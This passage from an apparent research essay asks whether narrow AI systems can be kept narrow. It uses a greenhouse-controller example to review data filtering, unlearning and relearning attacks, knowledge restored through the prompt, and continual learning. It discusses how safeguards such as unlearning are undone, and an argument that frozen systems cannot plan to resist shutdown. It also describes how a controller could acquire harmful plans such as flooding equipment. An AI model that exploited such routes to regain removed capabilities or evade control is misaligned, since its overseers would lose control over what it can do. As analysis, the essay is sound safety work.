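One result does favour keeping a system ignorant. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but no more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford think it had learned to separate familiar material from unfamiliar. A greenhouse model might similarly learn to leave unfamiliar outputs alone. But the filtered models were poor at telling unfamiliar subjects apart, such as neurology and infectious disease, so a greenhouse model might treat a harmless new vent just like the valve.

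### Whether the ignorance survives more training

Unlearning tries to suppress a trained model's knowledge of a subject. One common method, RMU, trains the model so that its internal representation of text on that subject resembles a random vector, while its representation of other text stays the same.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model. Researchers make the model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and check whether the others return. They would not return if the model had lost them, but the paper cites recovery rates above 88%. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a case in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of what a model had supposedly forgotten, and cites the conclusion that unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge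 rather than remove it.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that no unlearning method it tested withstood further training, but that reapplying the same change recovered part of the effect. A company that keeps control of its model could do this after every update with little extra work.

Filtering lasts longer than unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, over ten times more than models treated afterwards. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on unrelated text, the filtered ones stayed ignorant, while circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's processing of unwanted subjects, soon stopped working. This result matters more for the greenhouse, where nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard. A company that retrains its model on maintenance records would be more likely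 to accidentally undo unlearning than filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined the two approaches. They filtered medical documents out of the training text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one reversed step, which made the model worse at predicting the most strongly medical documents. The table shows results for their largest models, which have about one billion parameters. The middle columns give the increase in loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model, so higher numbers mean worse predictions. The last column shows how much medical text each model then needed to train on to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one.

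| Method | Loss on medicine | Loss on biology | Medical text needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

Recovery took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression during training as after filtering alone, and suppression damaged the model's biology knowledge less than RMU did. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training tokens. Filtering alone looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the tests differ. A model can learn to predict the style of medical papers long before it can answer specialised questions about them.

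Restoring filtered knowledge costs little for anyone who already has the right data. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost abilities of their largest protein model for about 80 dollars of computing time, and estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars if a suitable dataset already exists. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, since the benchmark's creators spent over 200,000 dollars on their datasets and questions. The need for data makes rare expertise hard to restore, but it would not stop a system from learning how a water valve works, because plumbing manuals explain it.

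*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a different approach. Training confines knowledge of a subject to chosen parameters, which developers can then delete. The paper reports a better trade-off than filtering between removing the unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest, though the method needs some extra computing power. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run can yield two models, one with the knowledge and one without. A supplier could then sell the model with the knowledge to greenhouses that have valves and the other to greenhouses that don't.

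O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had another model rewrite a separate collection of documents on the unwanted subject with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed these into the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

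### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

*UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even a perfect method of unlearning would not keep a model ignorant, because the model could learn the removed material again if somebody put it in the prompt.

*Deep Ignorance* tested the idea with 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summary, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood both further training and a summary in the prompt.

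One result seems to conflict with this. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) used gradient ascent to make a six-billion-parameter model forget some material, which lowered its score on that material from 78.9 to zero. Putting five examples from the same material in the prompt raised the score only to 0.01. But those examples did not contain the answers to the test questions, whereas the summaries did. Gradient ascent also tends to damage a model's general abilities when developers apply it after training, so the model may have been unable to use the examples.

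An engineer's description of a new tool in the prompt has the same effect as those summaries. If filtering had removed everything about water from a model's training, the entry "open_valve: releases water from the roof sprinklers, which cools the room" would remove both the action limit and the knowledge limit. The model could then use the valve to cool the room, but it still wouldn't know that water ruins electrical equipment. A model with ordinary training might at least ask where the pipe runs, to check whether the water could reach any equipment.

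## Whether learning after deployment widens a specialised system's knowledge

Excluding information about water from a controller's training data limits only what the controller knows at delivery. Many systems continue to gain information after that, and researchers are working to make them gain more. Whether the controller later learns about water depends on whether it keeps learning and what information it receives.

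### Four routes to new knowledge

Suppose the controller cannot operate the valve yet, but a gardener opens it by hand on hot afternoons and a meter on the pipe logs each opening. The controller could learn from these records that water cools the room.

| Route | What happens in the greenhouse | Does "frozen" still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates in use | Each new reading adjusts the controller's parameters | No |
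| Stored memories | The system writes "room cooled while valve open" in a file and reads it the next day | To the weights, but not to the behaviour |
| Retrieved documents | A search adds the valve's manual to the text the system reads | To the weights, but anyone who edits the manual can change the behaviour |
| Scheduled retraining on logs | The supplier trains the next version on the summer's readings | Only until the next version arrives |

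Providers usually change a language model's weights by retraining it. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), they update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. But Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code to programmers, takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one, according to *Position*. An engineer who tested the greenhouse controller in May would have to test it again when a new version arrived in July.

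Retraining a system on its own logs adds only what the logs contain. If nobody opens the valve all summer, the readings contain no trace of water, and a version trained on them learns nothing new about the valve.

### The argument from frozen weights

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay written for a Future Fund prize competition, argues that freezing a narrow system's weights keeps it from taking over. It reasons that a frozen network cannot form new memories, so it cannot keep track of which steps of a plan it has completed and cannot carry out a plan with several stages. The network can only respond to each prompt, and therefore cannot develop a strategy to stop people from switching it off.

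A system without memory can still carry out a long plan if its surroundings show how far the plan has progressed. AlphaGo's developers stopped training it before it played the champion Lee Sedol, and it still won by carrying out plans over many moves, because the board showed the result of every move so far. A greenhouse policy that has stopped learning can likewise run the water for twelve minutes on a hot afternoon without remembering when it started, because each temperature reading shows how much cooling remains.

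The claim about memories also fails when developers let the system keep notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested a method called ACE, in which a language model with fixed weights maintains a written playbook and adds, keeps or drops entries as it gains experience. On chains of tasks in which each step changed the conditions for the next, the model did better with the playbook than without it at every chain length, although its success rate fell as the chains grew longer. GPT-5 also improved with undocumented tools after a second model rewrote their documentation, with no change to GPT-5's weights.

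The argument holds for a network that starts every call from the same text and has no notes, no search and no later versions, because it cannot learn from earlier calls. But a company that wants useful assistants has reasons to provide varied starting text, notes, search and later versions, and it can provide the first three while accurately describing the weights as fixed. The essay also doesn't cover plans that the network learned in training. If the supplier trained the controller in a simulator where flooding the cupboard at dawn put out the hot lamps, the frozen version could already have that plan when it arrives.

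### The case for letting deployed systems learn

*Position*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues against freezing systems that cannot reach the best possible policy but still receive a trustworthy reward signal while in use, because a system that ignores this signal performs worse than it could. The argument applies to the greenhouse, where the thermometer keeps showing how close the room is to 20 °C, but not to a checkers program that has already solved the game and has nothing left to improve.

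The paper gives four reasons why such a system's circumstances keep changing:

- Its own actions alter its surroundings. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of video changes what its users like.
- Outside conditions change, as when seasons turn or equipment wears out.
- People change its goals, sometimes because they have given it new capabilities.
- It meets sequences of actions and observations that never came up in training, including rare disasters that it wrongly treats as impossible.

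A new valve could involve all four. The last describes the flood, since a controller trained on heaters has had no opportunity to observe a flood.

The paper illustrates the drawback of freezing a policy with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A fixed policy eventually fails as friction builds up, but one that keeps learning continues to work.

Engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before they release it, but *Position* argues that the world will change anyway, so a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. This argument is convincing for rust but weaker for the valve, because a policy with no output for the valve does not gain one by degrading, whereas a learner with a spare output may find a use for it.

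The recommended safeguards are constant monitoring and a fallback policy that takes over when the learner behaves unexpectedly. *Position* acknowledges that a system has nothing to learn from without a reward signal, and the cupboard provides none.

### Learning to use added actions

Some researchers have built learners specifically for cases where the set of actions changes. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, whose agent explores each new set of actions without reward, separates choosing an effect from choosing an action. An encoder f turns the states before and after an action into a code, e = f(s, s′). A decoder g learns to identify the action from the code by minimising

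−Σ log g(a | f(s, s′)).

If the decoder gives the right action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.11 to the sum, compared with about 1.61 for a blind guess among five actions. After this stage, the policy learns to output a code for a change, and the decoder picks an action that produces that change.

When new actions arrive, the decoder gains new outputs with random weights, and the agent takes 10,000 random steps to find out what the actions do. A penalty discourages changes to the old decoder weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The policy then resumes training for reward.

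The test used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, with versions of one task that had three, five and seven actions. The agent trained for 3 million steps on each version. The table shows the average score, from 0 to 1, across all three versions at the end of training.

| Method | Actions added over time | Actions removed over time |
|---|---|---|
| Action-Adaptive Continual Learning | 0.90 | 0.80 |
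| Ordinary further training | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| CLEAR, which replays old experience | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Access to all the action sets throughout | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Ordinary training did almost as well as the special method when actions were added, so a company would not need unusual techniques to start using a new valve. Removing actions did much more damage than adding them.

The researchers set the step budgets in advance, so the agent may have needed fewer steps. The scores are also weak evidence of its skill with the new actions. The agent's score on the seven-action version had already risen by 0.89 after it trained with only three actions. It could have made that gain with the three moves it knew, because the larger set included them and they were enough to cross an empty room.

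At one step a minute, 10,000 random steps would take a greenhouse controller about a week. With five outputs, it would open the valve for about 2,000 of those minutes, and the chance of the valve staying open for ten minutes in a row would be below one in a thousand. The decoder would therefore learn that the valve cools the room, almost certainly without a flood. A policy trained only on heaters would still need some more training to start targeting cooler air. The full 3 million steps would take nearly six years, but a task this simple should need far fewer.

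*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) uses a simpler kind of learner. Its method, MORPHIN, keeps a table of estimated future rewards, with one row per action and one column per state. A new action gets a row of zeros. The agent then returns to acting completely at random and gradually becomes less random as it learns.

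MORPHIN also learns faster when its predictions are badly wrong. Its learning rate is

α + (α_max − α) / (1 + e^(−(|error| − k))),

where the error is the gap between the predicted and actual value of an action. In the experiments α was 0.1 and k was 5. If α_max were 0.9, the rate would be about 0.1 for an error of 0, 0.5 for an error of 5 and nearly 0.9 for an error of 10.

De la Rosa and colleagues added a "jump" action to a nine-by-nine grid world after 300 of 400 episodes. In the remaining 100 episodes, their method, MORPHIN, found a better route that used the jump. An ordinary learner kept to its old route because, although it was still learning, it was exploring little by the time the jump became available. So learning after deployment does not guarantee that a system will find out what a new actuator does. The 1.7-fold gain in efficiency that the paper highlights comes from a different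 test, in which the goal moved.

A second experiment simulated traffic lights. When traffic grew heavier, MORPHIN detected the fall in reward, received signal settings suited to heavier traffic and soon recovered. It missed a later change to lighter traffic because the rewards stayed within their earlier range.

A new output added to a language model can start with nonzero weights. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) sets the initial weights of new outputs so that the model is about as likely to choose an action as to write its description. If the description is a single word, the new output copies that word's weights. An engineer could therefore give an output described as "water" a useful starting point before any training.

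### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Continued learning broadens a system only if the system can add new skills and keep the old ones, and neural networks have trouble with both. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) distinguishes catastrophic forgetting, which erases old knowledge, from loss of plasticity, which prevents a network from acquiring new knowledge. The essay in favour of frozen narrow systems lists forgetting as one of the two main obstacles to a machine that could add skills without limit.

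The most thorough evidence on plasticity comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. The tasks stayed equally hard, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model, or worse.

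Networks trained by reinforcement learning also lost plasticity. Dohare and colleagues used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Even with constant ground friction, the robot's performance rose for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode, and most of the network's units had become inactive.

Loss of plasticity could in principle keep an old controller from learning about a new valve. But at one step a minute, the greenhouse controller would take nearly six years to reach the number of steps at which the robot began to fail, and 38 years to reach 20 million. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differ so much. A network in that condition would also be useless for its original job, so the company would replace it.

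Developers can also prevent the loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues did so with continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of little-used units to random values at each step. A penalty on large weights helped too, while some popular techniques, including dropout and the Adam optimiser, made the problem worse. Raising the learning rate again can restore much of a network's early ability to learn, according to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025). *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that the problem is less severe when conditions change gradually, as they do in a greenhouse over the seasons. Adding a new valve is an abrupt change, but it happens only once. If these methods fail, a company can discard the network and train a new one on old and new data together, which Dohare and colleagues describe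 as the most common practice.

Forgetting is also an unreliable safeguard, because a system can lose cautious behaviour as easily as skills. A controller that learned to stop the water at nine minutes could stop doing so after a winter in which it never opened the valve.

### Whether language models accumulate knowledge

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests whether learning a series of narrow subjects produces broader competence. Its experiments used eight methods to update Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on 500 examples from each of three unrelated subjects in turn (using software tools, answering finance questions and answering biology questions). All eight methods started from the same point.

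GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions but not its weights, raised performance on finance by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was lost after the biology stage. Only SDFT, which keeps the model's answers close to its earlier ones while training it on a new subject, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

Accumulating knowledge and correcting it turned out to require different methods. In another experiment, the model had to learn facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without forgetting those that had stayed the same. Methods that preserved old knowledge, such as SDFT, struggled to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning replaced them best, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward signal. A greenhouse model that learned through a method like SDFT might remember how to use its heater but keep treating a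 replacement valve like the old one.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested Qwen3 models that learned twenty facts one at a time. Whether a model kept a fact depended on how it was trained on later ones. Models applied a fact to unfamiliar questions better after seeing it in varied examples than after strict repetition.

The experiments used small models and short sequences, so larger models may retain more. They show that a model can become competent in several fields through successive updates, but the model did so here because the researchers supplied material from several fields.

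### What the learner has to learn from

Systems that companies update after deployment show how much the data matters. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers to passengers with a system that keeps learning from the results. *Position* describes it as the first documented ride-matching algorithm to learn this way. Lyft says the system adds millions of rides and over $30 million in revenue a year.

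The system learns how demand varies with the hour, the season and events such as concerts. However long it runs, completed rides give it information only about the market for rides. But if Lyft also let it set fares, it could try different ones and begin to learn from the same kind of data how passengers respond to prices. It could learn to use this new actuator without broader training.

Factory maintenance is an even narrower example. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of data from the engineering company Bosch to study models that predict when machines need maintenance. During that time, 25 product configurations entered production. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. The models had to handle new configurations without losing accuracy on old ones, but they were always learning the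 same kind of thing.

Cursor Tab's task is just as specialised, but its data is much broader. It handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which of its suggestions programmers accept. Its developers report that this training cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. The requests cover whatever its users are writing, which presumably includes control software for pumps and valves. A system with one job can therefore learn from a wide range of subjects.

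Recommendation systems learn continually while their set of actions changes, because every new product or video is something new to recommend. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) presents an algorithm that adapts automatically as the size of that set changes. However, the new actions all do the same kind of thing, so learning about another video does not broaden the system's knowledge much.

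Learning after deployment thus tends to keep a system up to date within its domain but does not by itself teach it about others. This limit offers little protection against a new actuator, because using the actuator brings its effects into the domain. Before the engineer connects the valve, the greenhouse's readings may contain nothing about water, but they will show the water's cooling effect as soon as the controller opens the valve. As with safe exploration, the controller may still learn nothing about the flood.

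A supplier can broaden the data its controllers learn from without changing how any one controller learns. Suppose it runs 100 greenhouses, ten of which have valves, with pipes well clear of any electrical cupboard. If each valve is open for 12 minutes on each of 100 hot days, the ten sites record 12,000 minutes of cooling and no floods. The supplier trains the next version on logs from all 100 sites and installs it at every one. The other 90 controllers can now operate a valve, although their sites don't have one. If an engineer then connects a valve beside a cupboard, the controller will cause a flood on the first hot afternoon. A log from one site where water had reached the cupboard and cut off the heater would have given the new version some evidence of the danger.
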